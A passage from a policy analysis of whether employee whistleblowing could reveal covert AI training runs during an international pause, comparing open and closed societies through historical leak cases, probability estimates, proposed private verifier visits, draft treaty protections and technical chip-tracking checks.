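European Union law offers broader protection. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It bans retaliation, and an employer that dismisses someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had another reason. Employees may go straight to an authority, such as the EU's AI Office, which has run an encrypted channel for anonymous tips since November 2025. The directive also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger.

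But the AI Act sets no limit on training. A company must notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, so an engineer might be able to report a failure to notify. This duty applies only to companies that intend to offer the model in Europe, and a company that planned to keep its model secret could say it had no such intention. The rules would protect engineers at the French developer Mistral, but not those at Google DeepMind in London.

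Good laws may not remove the fear of retaliation, because an employer can give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections were unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that remaining staff will have noticed.

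### How willing are AI staff to be named?

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 letter by employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 did not, according to a copy of the public list that a GitHub user saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026). The letter's own site listed 1,171 signatories soon afterwards.

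Signing the letter carried little obvious risk. It does not ask anyone to pause, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Yet almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. Some may have worried about how their employers would react, especially at Meta, whose chief executive attacked rival developers' talk of "doom" on the day the letter came out. Others may have wanted to avoid online abuse or visa trouble.

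An earlier letter, from 2024, was more critical of the companies, and a larger share of its signatories hid their names. In it, 13 current and former employees of AI developers complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out about risks, and six signed anonymously, The Hill reported. Both letters support Beri and Baker's suspicion that famous cases understate the demand for anonymity.

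Neither letter shows how many signatories would report a hidden training run. Supporting a policy alongside hundreds of colleagues is much easier than accusing one's own employer. Still, more than 800 people publicly told their government that it might need the ability to slow their industry down, and in September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, warning of existential risk. If a verifier heard nothing from such a workforce during a pause, that would be some reassurance, at least about projects that many of these people could see.

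### What happens when a democracy classifies the project?

If the American government ran a secret training project, many of these protections would not apply. SB 53 and the EU directive deal mainly with companies. The directive leaves national secrecy laws in force, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes. A cleared employee in the United States could lawfully report to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. These recipients are more independent than any available to a Chinese engineer, but they could not freely tell a foreign verifier what they had learned.

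Edward Snowden's case shows how hard it can be to expose a classified programme from inside a democracy. In June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order that Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), had given to journalists. The order required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records daily. The NSA had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since shortly after the September 2001 attacks.

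*USA Today* had described the collection in 2006, but the government did not confirm it. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the question, knew this was untrue, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so in public. A foreign verifier asking about a secret training run could be given a similar denial, even if an elected politician outside the executive knew the truth.

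Snowden flew to Hong Kong before the first story appeared and has lived in Russia since that summer. American prosecutors charged him with three offences, each carrying up to ten years in prison. Two were under the Espionage Act, which allows no public-interest defence, so he could not expect a jury to acquit him on the grounds that the programme he exposed was illegal. A Chinese engineer who told a verifier about a classified training run could not expect the run's illegality to protect them either.

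Mordechai Vanunu suffered more, although Israel also has elections, independent courts and newspapers that criticize the government. He worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona. In 1986 he gave *The Sunday Times* in London photographs and a detailed account of how the site made plutonium for weapons. Experts who questioned him for the newspaper concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear warheads, far more than most outsiders had believed.

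Just before the newspaper published the story, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A closed court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. He served the whole sentence, more than 11 years of it in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving Israel or speaking to foreigners without permission, and renewed these restrictions for many years. Few known cases from closed states involve a harsher response.

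Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu's disclosure did not expose a treaty violation. It did not lead to inspections, and Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

Snowden's disclosures had more effect. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended it that year. Prosecutors did not charge the journalists who published his documents, and his partner was free to join him in Moscow. If he had exposed a secret training run, a foreign verifier could have followed the debate about it in American newspapers, court judgments and congressional hearings. Secrecy law put Snowden himself in a position closer to that of a whistleblower in a closed society, but it did much less to restrict people who wanted to act on his information.

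Some people report wrongdoing even in secretive organizations. Intelligence was the most common industry in Beri and Baker's sample, with 20% of the cases, and three cases involved the NSA. But of the four whistleblowers who sought anonymity, two lost it, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner. Both had leaked classified American documents, and both went to prison.

### How much does a silent year prove?

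A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates when the difference between open and closed societies matters most. Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is training covertly. If it is, 200 insiders know about the run and recognise it as a violation. Each has a 1% chance of making a credible report in a given year in an open society, and a 0.05% chance in a closed one. The insiders decide independently, and nobody makes a false report.

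In the open society, each insider has a 99% chance of saying nothing for a year. The chance that all 200 say nothing is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one report is about 87%. In the closed society, each insider has a 99.95% chance of saying nothing. The chance that all 200 stay silent is then about 90%, so the chance of a report is only about 10%.

Suppose a year passes without a report. The verifier can estimate the chance that a developer is cheating by considering 1,000 developers in the same position, 200 cheating and 800 honest. None of the 800 honest developers produces a report. In the open society, about 27 of the 200 cheats also produce none, so 27 of the 827 developers without reports are cheating, or 3%. In the closed society, about 181 of the cheats produce none, so 181 of the 981 developers without reports are cheating, or 18%.

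In general, the verifier's new estimate is *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the original estimate and *s* is the chance that a cheating developer would produce no reports.

| Insiders who know | Society | Chance of a report within a year, if the developer is cheating | Chance that it is cheating, after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Open | 87% | 3% |
| 200 | Closed | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | Open | 18% | 17% |
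| 20 | Closed | 1% | 20% |

With 200 insiders, a year without reports is strong evidence that the developer is keeping the pause in the open society, but barely any evidence in the closed one. With 20 insiders, it is weak evidence in either. A project in the closed society would need about 4,000 insiders for their silence to be as informative as that of 200 in the open one. On these numbers, a verifier learns almost as little from silence at a small project in California as from silence at a large one in China.

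The 0.05% figure for the closed society may be too high. The Soviet germ weapons programme had roughly 460 fully cleared people and ran for about 17½ years before one of them gave a detailed report, which implies that each person had about a 0.012% chance of reporting per year. With 200 insiders at that rate, a year without reports would leave the verifier's estimate at almost exactly 20%.

The 1% figure for the open society could also be too high. If 200 people each have a 1% chance of reporting in a year, the first report should arrive after about six months on average. That seems quick compared with Beri and Baker's cases, in which wrongdoing that was eventually exposed lasted a median of about three years. If the first report took three years on average, the chance of one in a given year would be 28%, and a year without a report would lower the verifier's estimate only from 20% to 15%.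 The three-year figure may be too pessimistic, because it includes the time between someone reporting the wrongdoing and it being stopped. But a verifier that assumed 1% without evidence could be far too confident that an American developer was honest.

The assumption that nobody makes false reports affects how the verifier should interpret a report. Suppose instead that every developer, honest or not, has a 5% chance each year of attracting a credible false accusation. With 200 insiders, a report would then raise the verifier's estimate of the probability of cheating to 81% in the open society but only 41% in the closed one. False reports would be equally common in both, but genuine reports would be much rarer in the closed society, so a larger share of its reports would be false. The estimates after a silent year would not change, because false accusations are just as likely against honest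 developers as against cheating ones.

### What if the insiders all keep quiet for the same reason?

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that insiders decide independently. Colleagues have the same managers, sign the same agreements and hear the same explanation of a project's purpose. They also learn from each other's experience. If a company fires the first engineer who complains, the other 199 may all become less willing to speak.

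Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a cheating developer in the open society has found a way to silence everyone, such as persuading the government to classify the run. Otherwise, the 200 insiders act independently as before. The chance of a silent year from a cheating developer then rises from 13% to 35%, and the verifier's estimate of the chance of cheating after a silent year rises from 3% to 8%. Even if a million people knew about the run, that estimate could not fall below 6%.

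Such a common obstacle is more likely in a closed society, but a verifier could more easily overlook it in an open one.

A violator also chooses who knows. The 1% figure might be right for a developer's whole staff but wrong for the 20 people whom the chief executive trusts with a secret. Those 20 may hold valuable shares, believe in the project or have taken part in it from the start. Taking part does not always keep people quiet, since between 20% and 33% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were themselves complicit in the wrongdoing. (The prospect of exposure may also deter a developer from cheating in the first place, in which case the verifier's original estimate should be lower.)

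### What if AI does the researchers' work?

If automation proceeds as Scher expects, it would weaken employee evidence most in open societies. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A large training run now involves people who prepare the data, write the code, start the job, monitor it and repair it when chips fail. Each of them might notice that the official description is wrong. If AI agents did most of these tasks, a handful of managers could give the instructions and read the results, and everyone else might see only a busy cluster.

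Suppose automation reduces the number of people who know about the run from 200 to 20. According to the table, the chance of cheating after a silent year rises from 3% to 17% in the open society, but only from 18% to 20% in the closed one. The open society loses most of its advantage. Having fewer insiders makes little difference in the closed society because they were unlikely to report anyway.

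The number may not fall that far if data-centre workers remain, as Baker and colleagues suggested they might. These workers could report that a cluster was running at full capacity when its owner had declared it idle. But if the owner said it was serving customers, the workers could not easily tell training from ordinary use. Their reports would be most useful to a verifier that could compare them with the owner's declarations.

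Automation could also produce new whistleblowers. At least a third of the people in Beri and Baker's sample had a grudge, and researchers who lose their jobs to AI may well have one. Some would know about plans for a covert run or the work that led to it. But they would have left before the run began, and in most of Beri and Baker's cases the whistleblower still worked for the organisation.

AI agents would presumably notice a violation too, since they would be doing the work. But the violator would choose the agents, write their instructions and control their access to the outside world, so a verifier should not give their silence the same weight as the silence of 200 people.

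### Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

The evidence suggests that open and closed societies differ only in degree in how likely insiders are to report. The Soviet germ weapons programme and the NSA's collection of phone records both had employees who objected, and both stayed officially secret for more than a decade. Pasechnik, Snowden and Vanunu all left their countries before speaking. Mirzayanov published in Moscow and won his case, while Vanunu spent 18 years in an Israeli prison. Several of these cases don't fit a rule that employee evidence works in democracies and fails elsewhere.

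The kind of project matters about as much as the country. A Chinese start-up hiding a training run from Beijing might be easier to detect than a classified American project with 20 trusted staff, because the start-up's engineers would have less reason to think the state wanted them to keep quiet. The record of leaks from Chinese technology companies makes this plausible but is too limited to prove it.

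The gap is still very large at the extremes. In the calculation, insiders in the open society are 20 times as likely to report, which makes a year of silence strong evidence there and almost no evidence in the other society. The real ratio is unknown because nobody has counted the employees in either kind of society who discovered a serious violation and said nothing.

The difference between open and closed societies is closest to a difference in kind, rather than degree, after somebody has reported. In an open society, journalists can look for a second source, courts can order a company to produce its records, and legislators can call its executives to testify, all without the government's permission. Snowden could not safely go home, but other people used his documents to win a court case and change the law. An engineer in a closed society who got word of covert training out would have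 no such help at home, and the verifier would have to confirm the report from abroad.

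## Could an agreement create a safe way to report from inside a closed state?

An agreement could give an engineer in a closed state a private place to talk to a verifier and an innocent reason for going there. It would be less able to protect the engineer afterwards, or to ensure that the people who visit the verifier include some who know about covert training. Inspectors in Iraq had the right to interview staff, but most of the people they invited refused to come alone.

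### Citizens as inspectors

Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), a collection of American studies on how to police a ban on major weapons, included a section on "inspection by the people", in which citizens would report their own government's violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would also use aerial photography, financial audits and radiation monitoring. Melman's figures imply that building enough large missiles to devastate a major country would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, so many people could notice. Covert training might involve only a few hundred people, or far fewer if AI does most of the research.

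RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed looking for people who knew about a violation instead of for the weapons. Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993) describes several more proposals. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted everyone to have a duty to report violations to a UN inspection service, which would offer rewards and asylum to informants and their families. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and could reclaim if the report proved false. Lewis Bohn wanted every country to make it a crime to hide a violation from inspectors, and a government's failure to publicise this law would itself count as a major violation.

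A 1958 poll in six countries, which William Evan analysed for Melman's volume, suggested that people would report secret work on nuclear weapons. In every country, clear majorities thought citizens should have a duty to report it, and at least half of respondents said they would. Across the whole survey, 84% of scientists and engineers were willing to report, compared with 69% of everyone else, but scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the sample.

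However, all six countries were democracies, and saying yes to a pollster carries no risk. Melman recognised that inspection would have to adapt to the Soviet bloc, where workers had no independent organisations and had learned over many years to keep information secret.

Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, revived the idea after the Cold War as *societal verification*, which means checking a treaty with the help of the whole community as well as technical experts. He thought inspection methods that were 90% to 95% effective would be enough for most weapons, but not for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, because a state could blackmail others with a few hidden bombs. He wanted citizens' reports to fill the gap, and he wanted scientific organisations to watch for colleagues who changed jobs or stopped publishing.

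Rotblat answered the objection about closed societies by imagining what Iraq would do if most states had signed such a treaty. If Saddam Hussein refused to join, other states would assume he wanted nuclear weapons and would restrict Iraq's trade. If he joined, he would have to allow international monitoring offices into the country and let citizens report to them, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

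Iraq soon provided a partial test, since Hussein Kamel talked to UN inspectors only after he had fled to Jordan. Iraq had not given its citizens a legal right to report, though Kamel probably would not have trusted such a right.

Even a democracy may punish someone who exposes a treaty violation. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, and in 1929 Carl von Ossietzky's weekly magazine published an article suggesting that the army was secretly building one. In 1931 Germany's highest court sentenced Ossietzky and the article's author to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets.

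*New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a US State Department speech from about 2012, argued that the internet had brought Rotblat's idea closer to reality. But a state that monitors phones and messaging apps can also use the internet to catch people who report.

### A visit to the verifier's office

Baker and colleagues propose a way to report without using the internet. The developer would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier had physically secured, perhaps near the developer's offices. All visits would be the same length, so an engineer who had something to report would not stand out.

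Suppose China has joined a pause and accepted this scheme. An engineer at a developer in Hangzhou has noticed that a job labelled "evaluation" is really a training run. The engineer will visit the verifier's office next month if the developer includes them on its list of relevant staff.

Who is on the list matters more than the number of visits. If the list has 500 names, including 20 people who know about the run, and the verifier picks 50 names at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will attend, but no chance if the developer leaves all 20 off the list.

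Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check who the relevant staff are. The verifier could look at publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their job requires, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. If the developer sent impostors or an incomplete group, one of the visitors might reveal it. These checks could show that a well-known researcher was missing, but they probably wouldn't reveal a new military team that had never published anything.

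A violator might need experts in hardware security to fool the verifier's monitoring equipment, and these specialists may be easier for the verifier to find. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers in this field, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe. A verifier could try to meet most of the leading ones, including those who had never worked for an AI developer.

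Before the visit, a manager could coach the engineer. The developer has a legitimate reason to meet with staff and remind them not to reveal trade secrets, and the manager could use the same meeting to warn them about prison or agree on an explanation of the "evaluation" job. The verifier could ask several people about the job separately and compare their answers. But honest colleagues may give different answers because they misremember things, and identical answers from 20 people may be either rehearsed or true.

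The building would be hard to secure in a closed state. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow because Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure. It eventually had to rebuild the top floors with American workers. A verifier would want to bring its own builders and materials, and would have to search visitors for recorders their employer might have told them to carry.

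Once inside, the engineer would check some of the developer's declarations on a computer that the developer had loaded with information such as training code and the number of chips each project was using. Representatives of the developer and the verifier would stay in the room, but neither could see the screen. The verifier would be confident that the engineer had read the declaration, and the developer would be confident that its secrets were safe.

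To check that the developer had not prepared a special version for the visit, the verifier could compute the file's *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could then compare this with the hash of the declaration the developer had submitted elsewhere.

This step might work even if the engineer did not know that anyone was breaking the pause. The declaration might list the evaluation job as using 2,000 chips for three days, when the engineer had seen it use 10,000 for three weeks. The engineer would only have to say that the entry was wrong. But a run in an undeclared data centre would not appear in the file, and an engineer who knew only one part of a project might find that part described correctly.

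Baker and colleagues would then limit the conversation between the engineer and the verifier to agreed questions and a small amount of information, such as a general description of the violation and where to look. Nobody could hand over code or model weights. To protect itself from spying, the developer could afterwards ask its staff whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets, but this would also give managers an excuse to question the engineer about the whole conversation.

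Equal visits hide which visitor reported, but a later inspection can reveal that somebody did. Suppose 300 people visit in March, and in April the verifier asks to inspect one building in Guizhou. If only 12 of the visitors knew about that building, investigators would have 12 suspects. The verifier could inspect several sites to disguise which one it suspected, or wait until it had other evidence, but waiting would give the violator time to finish the training run.

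A completely private conversation would help only if the engineer wanted to report. Baker and colleagues suggest training, hiring practices, rewards and public statements by leaders to encourage people to speak. They do not know whether these would be enough against a determined effort to select loyal staff and compartmentalise the work.

Suppose again that a developer in a closed society has a 20% chance of cheating and that 200 people would know if it did. If regular visits made each of them ten times as likely to report, the chance of at least one report in a year would rise from 10% to 63%. After a year without a report, the verifier could lower its estimate of the chance of cheating to 8%, compared with 18% without the visits. If only 20 people knew, the estimate would still be 18% with the visits. The tenfold increase is a guess, and the visits would achieve nothing if none of the people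 who knew could attend.

A pilot could test parts of the scheme. Melman's project asked three teams to plan how they would evade inspection. A verifier could similarly ask a developer to hide a harmless project for six months, with some staff told to conceal it, and see whether the interviewers noticed. That would test the coaching and the list of names, but not how staff behave when they fear prison.

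### Could a treaty protect the engineer afterwards?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, has the most detailed protections. They cover employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report a violation in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates at risk because of the report. Governments could not prosecute these people, restrict their movements or let employers dismiss them for reporting. Confidentiality agreements that prevented a report would be void.

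Member states would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, give them travel documents and arrange a safe route out. According to the notes to the draft, the IAEA's agreements encourage internal reporting but do not protect an informant from retaliation by their own government.

Mistreating a whistleblower would itself break the treaty. The Executive Council, which the United States and China would initially run, could respond with extra monitoring, a demand for chips or a call for sanctions. A government that punished a whistleblower could therefore face these measures even after the training run had ended.

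But a government could bring an unrelated charge, such as tax evasion, and the council might be unable to prove that the report was the real reason. The verifier might also have to reveal that the engineer was its source in order to defend them.

Two clauses of the draft treaty seem to conflict. One requires its inspectorate to protect whistleblowers' identities and reveal them only when strictly necessary. The other requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If the second clause applied to names, the inspectorate would have to tell the Chinese government the name of any engineer in Hangzhou who reported to it. The treaty would need to explicitly exempt names.

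China could also learn something from a request to inspect the site. Under the draft, a government must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centre, and it would want to know what had prompted the request. *Article X*, an alternative wording on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority, but while the council had two members, a majority would still need both.

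Asylum is easiest to provide once the whole family is abroad. The case of Chen Guangcheng, a blind legal activist, shows what can happen when the family is still in China. In April 2012 he escaped from house arrest and reached the American embassy in Beijing. He left after six days under an agreement between the two governments, then said that officials had threatened his wife. In May, China let the couple and their two children fly to the United States. That November a court sentenced his nephew to more than three years in prison for injuring officials who had burst into the family home while looking for Chen.

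Chen's case suggests that a powerful state can negotiate an exit for someone's spouse and children but may not be able to protect the wider family. Chen was also famous, and an unknown engineer might get less help. The verifier's building would need the same legal protection from entry as an embassy, or police could walk in.

An engineer who did get out might still have trouble qualifying as a refugee. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but China could argue that it only wanted to prosecute the engineer for an ordinary crime. The notes to the draft suggest that states may need to amend or supplement the convention to cover AI whistleblowers.

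A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Another country could pass a similar law to take in a few engineers, but China might not let them leave.

Scher also recommends asylum that covers the whistleblower's family. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert projects. His 2026 catalogue includes interviews with researchers, which their home government might oversee to prevent misconduct. The MIRI draft has a similar provision. An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), instead recommended neutral settings and guarantees of safety.

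An observer from an engineer's own government could stop interviewers from recruiting the engineer as a spy or bullying them into revealing trade secrets. But few engineers would report covert training in front of an official from the government that ordered it. Separate interviews could solve this. An observer would be present when inspectors question staff about technical details, and anyone could raise concerns with inspectors in a private meeting.

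Scher also lists sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit researchers for a covert project. These could make whistleblowing harder. Engineers who know that people may approach them under false identities have more reason to suspect that someone claiming to be from the verifier is testing their loyalty.

### What happened when inspectors could interview staff?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility they inspect, but representatives of the inspected state are present and can object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists, the state receives the question in writing and can answer it in place of the employee. The inspectors can record a refusal in their report. These rules work for questions about how a plant operates, but they would not let a chemist secretly report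 a violation.

Routine inspections also go only to declared sites, so inspectors don't interview the staff of a hidden one. The convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has yet used this power.

Interviews may achieve little when a government controls them, as happened in Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the following year a team from the convention's inspectorate began investigating gaps in its declaration. The team questioned people from the weapons programme and held many rounds of talks, but from 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's leading technical expert. Most of the team's questions were still unanswered when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The inspectorate then said that more than 100 sites might be linked to the programme,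 while his government had declared fewer than 30.

Inspectors had much stronger rights in Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which let them interview anyone in private, at a place the inspectors chose. They could also help people leave Iraq with their families and interview them abroad. As written, these rights were close to what an engineer in a closed state would need.

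The inspectors first had to work out whom to invite. In January 2003 their chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had named some 400 people from its past chemical, biological and missile programmes. But earlier inspectors had interviewed or identified more than 3,500. Iraq then added about 80 names. A verifier without its own records could not have known how incomplete the first list was.

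By then the inspectors had invited 11 people to private interviews in Baghdad, and all had insisted on having an Iraqi official present. Blix suggested that they might want a witness to prove that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. By 7 March, 10 of the 38 people invited had accepted the inspectors' terms. Seven of those 10 had accepted in the previous week, as an American invasion approached.

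Blix said that it was difficult to rule out pressure on people interviewed in Iraq and that he would soon ask for interviews abroad. None had taken place when the inspectors left on 18 March, two days before the invasion.

The American government treated the refusals as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. But Iraq had no stockpiles, and its scientists may have been afraid of what would happen if they spoke alone to foreigners. An engineer at a Chinese developer that was complying with the pause could refuse a private interview for the same reason.

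The visits that Baker and colleagues propose would avoid part of this problem. Iraqi scientists had to choose whether to meet inspectors alone, and accepting could look disloyal. If every relevant employee must attend alone, nobody has to explain why they went. The engineer would still have no witness to prove that they had kept quiet, but hundreds of colleagues would be in the same position.

### Why would a closed state agree?

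A government that intended to keep a pause could still have good reasons to reject such visits. Foreign intelligence officers might use them to recruit spies, and the visits would show which engineers mattered most. Iran's experience supports this worry. Assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of leaking their names. The agency also wanted to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom it suspected of leading past weapons work, but Iran never allowed it before he was assassinated in 2020.

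Promises of asylum could also encourage engineers to leave for reasons unrelated to the pause. China might lose skilled researchers to the country it was competing with, and some engineers might invent violations to qualify. The verifier could limit this by granting asylum only to people whose reports it had confirmed or who faced a real threat because they had reported. But engineers would then have to risk reporting before they knew whether they would qualify.

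The visits might still be worth accepting for Beijing if they persuaded the United States to keep its side of the pause. They could also help Beijing catch a company that was hiding a training run from it, if the verifier told Beijing the location without naming the source. A government could start with a narrower version, in which staff answered a few agreed questions about chips and dates, and foreigners offered them no rewards.

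Some states have accepted intrusive checks because they wanted outsiders to believe them. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. His government let IAEA inspectors visit the sites and talk to people who had worked on the programme, and the inspectors found no sign of remaining weapons. But South Africa was moving towards democracy and wanted better relations with the world. A government that expected to stay in power and keep competing with its rivals might judge the risks of inspection differently.

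Rotblat replies that a refusal would itself be revealing. How much it reveals depends on how much more likely a cheating government is to refuse than an honest one. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a closed state will cheat. It expects a cheating government to refuse the visits 90% of the time, and an honest one to refuse 60% of the time because it fears spying. A refusal would then raise the verifier's estimate only to 27%, while acceptance would lower it to 6%.

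Acceptance would be much weaker evidence of honesty if the government could choose every visitor. Cheating would be easier to hide, so a cheating government might accept 30% of the time instead of 10%. If honest governments still accepted 40% of the time, the estimated chance that a government was cheating would fall only to 16% after it accepted. A weak scheme could therefore be easier to negotiate but provide little reassurance. These percentages are invented, and a verifier would have very few past cases from which to estimate real ones.

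A refusal would be more serious if it came after a state had agreed to the visits. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make non-cooperation a violation in its own right, and that verifiers could presume it hid a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The Iraqi interviews are a good reason to be careful with that presumption. If a developer stopped sending its engineers, the verifier could immediately declare a breach of the rules on visits and demand access to the developer's data centres, but it would need other evidence before concluding that the developer was training covertly.

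## What does the asymmetry mean for mutual restraint?

If the United States and China paused AI training and relied only on staff to report violations, the pause would bind the United States more tightly. Somebody would probably expose a large violation in California, while one in Hangzhou might stay hidden for years. This imbalance makes an agreement harder to reach, but inspectors could partly compensate for it by checking chips directly. A smaller agreement would also need less proof.

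### How large a penalty would deter cheating?

Suppose a state that breaks a pause gains *G* if nobody finds out and loses *L* if somebody does. If *p* is the chance of detection, the state can expect to gain (1 − *p*)*G* and lose *pL*. A state that cares only about this calculation will keep the pause if *L*/*G* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the invented example of 200 insiders, the chance that at least one reports a violation within a year is 87% in an open society and about 10% in a closed one. A penalty of 0.15 times the gain from cheating would be enough to deter it in the open society, but the penalty would have to be 9.5 times the gain in the closed one. The table shows how these figures change under other assumptions.

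| Checks on the developer | Penalty needed in the open society, as a multiple of the gain | Penalty needed in the closed society |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports over a year | 0.15 | 9.5 |
| Staff reports over six months | 0.58 | 19.5 |
| Staff reports over a year, plus an independent check that detects 70% of violations | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| The same two checks, with a one-in-four chance that both are useless | 0.39 | 0.83 |

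In the closed society, the second check would greatly reduce the necessary penalty, to 0.43 times the gain, even without staff reports. Adding staff reports lowers it only to 0.37 times the gain.

The 0.37 figure assumes that the second check and the staff fail for unrelated reasons. But a government could defeat both by moving the run to an undeclared military site, where inspectors count no chips and the developer's staff see nothing. If there were a one-in-four chance of this, the penalty would have to be 0.83 times the gain. Adding more checks that also miss such a site could never bring it below 0.33. And a government that knew it had such a site would expect little chance of detection, so few penalties would be large enough to deter it.

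*L* and *G* are hard to estimate. The gain could be large if leaders expected one secret model to give them a lasting advantage, or small if they feared the model. The penalty would depend on what other states were willing to do, and a violator that kept the trained model after being caught would lose less.

Deterrence also depends on how likely the violator's leaders think detection is. A government that watches its engineers closely may do so because it expects one of them to talk, so it might be easier to deter than a verifier would guess from the record of past leaks.

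### Should the open side refuse to pause?

Some sceptics of arms control doubt that a democracy would impose the penalty even after detecting a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It says the country keeps honouring the terms and "spirit" of an agreement long after its opponents have stopped.

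The institute's argument is about arms control in general, but it would also apply to a pause. If an American developer cheated, its engineers might tell the press, and Congress and the courts could then force it to stop. Chinese cheating would be discovered less often, and American officials who knew of it might keep quiet to save the agreement. Britain and the United States did something similar in 1990, when they protested privately about the Soviet germ weapons programme.

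The record is more mixed than this suggests. In 1983 American satellites found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, as the sceptics would expect. However, the Soviet Union never finished the radar, and in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it.

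The Trump administration's objection to restraint is broader. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their technological lead so they can counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. This would be a reason not to pause even if China were certain to comply.

Whether the open side should refuse a pause depends partly on how much a violator could achieve in secret. Suppose China would use a million chips in an open race but could hide only 50,000 during a pause, a twentieth of the computing power. If progress depended mainly on chips, the secret project would need many years to make up an American lead of one year. If progress depended mainly on better algorithms, or if a single run could produce a decisive advantage, 50,000 chips might be enough.

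If the United States refused to pause, it could keep training, but it would still have to guess what Chinese laboratories were doing. It would also give up any inspections that came with the agreement.

### Can other checks replace staff reports?

Technical checks could replace much of what staff might report from data centres that a state has declared. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas a violator could spread one training run across many buildings. Inspectors could start with existing methods, by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. They might be able to verify the location of future chips from how quickly the chips respond to signals from servers around the world, as long as nobody extracts the secret key that identifies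 each chip.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator keep a register of every job, and that the verifier rerun some of them in a data centre both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the remaining chip time was too little for a prohibited run. They doubt that a verifier could tell training from other work by power use alone if a government was trying to disguise the training.

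Another method would physically prevent large training runs. The operator would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. An engineer would not need to report a large training run labelled "evaluation", because such a run would be impractical. The verifier would need access to the building but not to any code.

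Most of these methods were not ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, and they expected many to need years of research. They thought one type of secure processor, which could compare a chip's memory with the job its operator had declared, might take less than two years to design and test. They also considered whistleblowers and interviews useful for checking many kinds of claims, so they did not propose replacing them entirely with technical methods.

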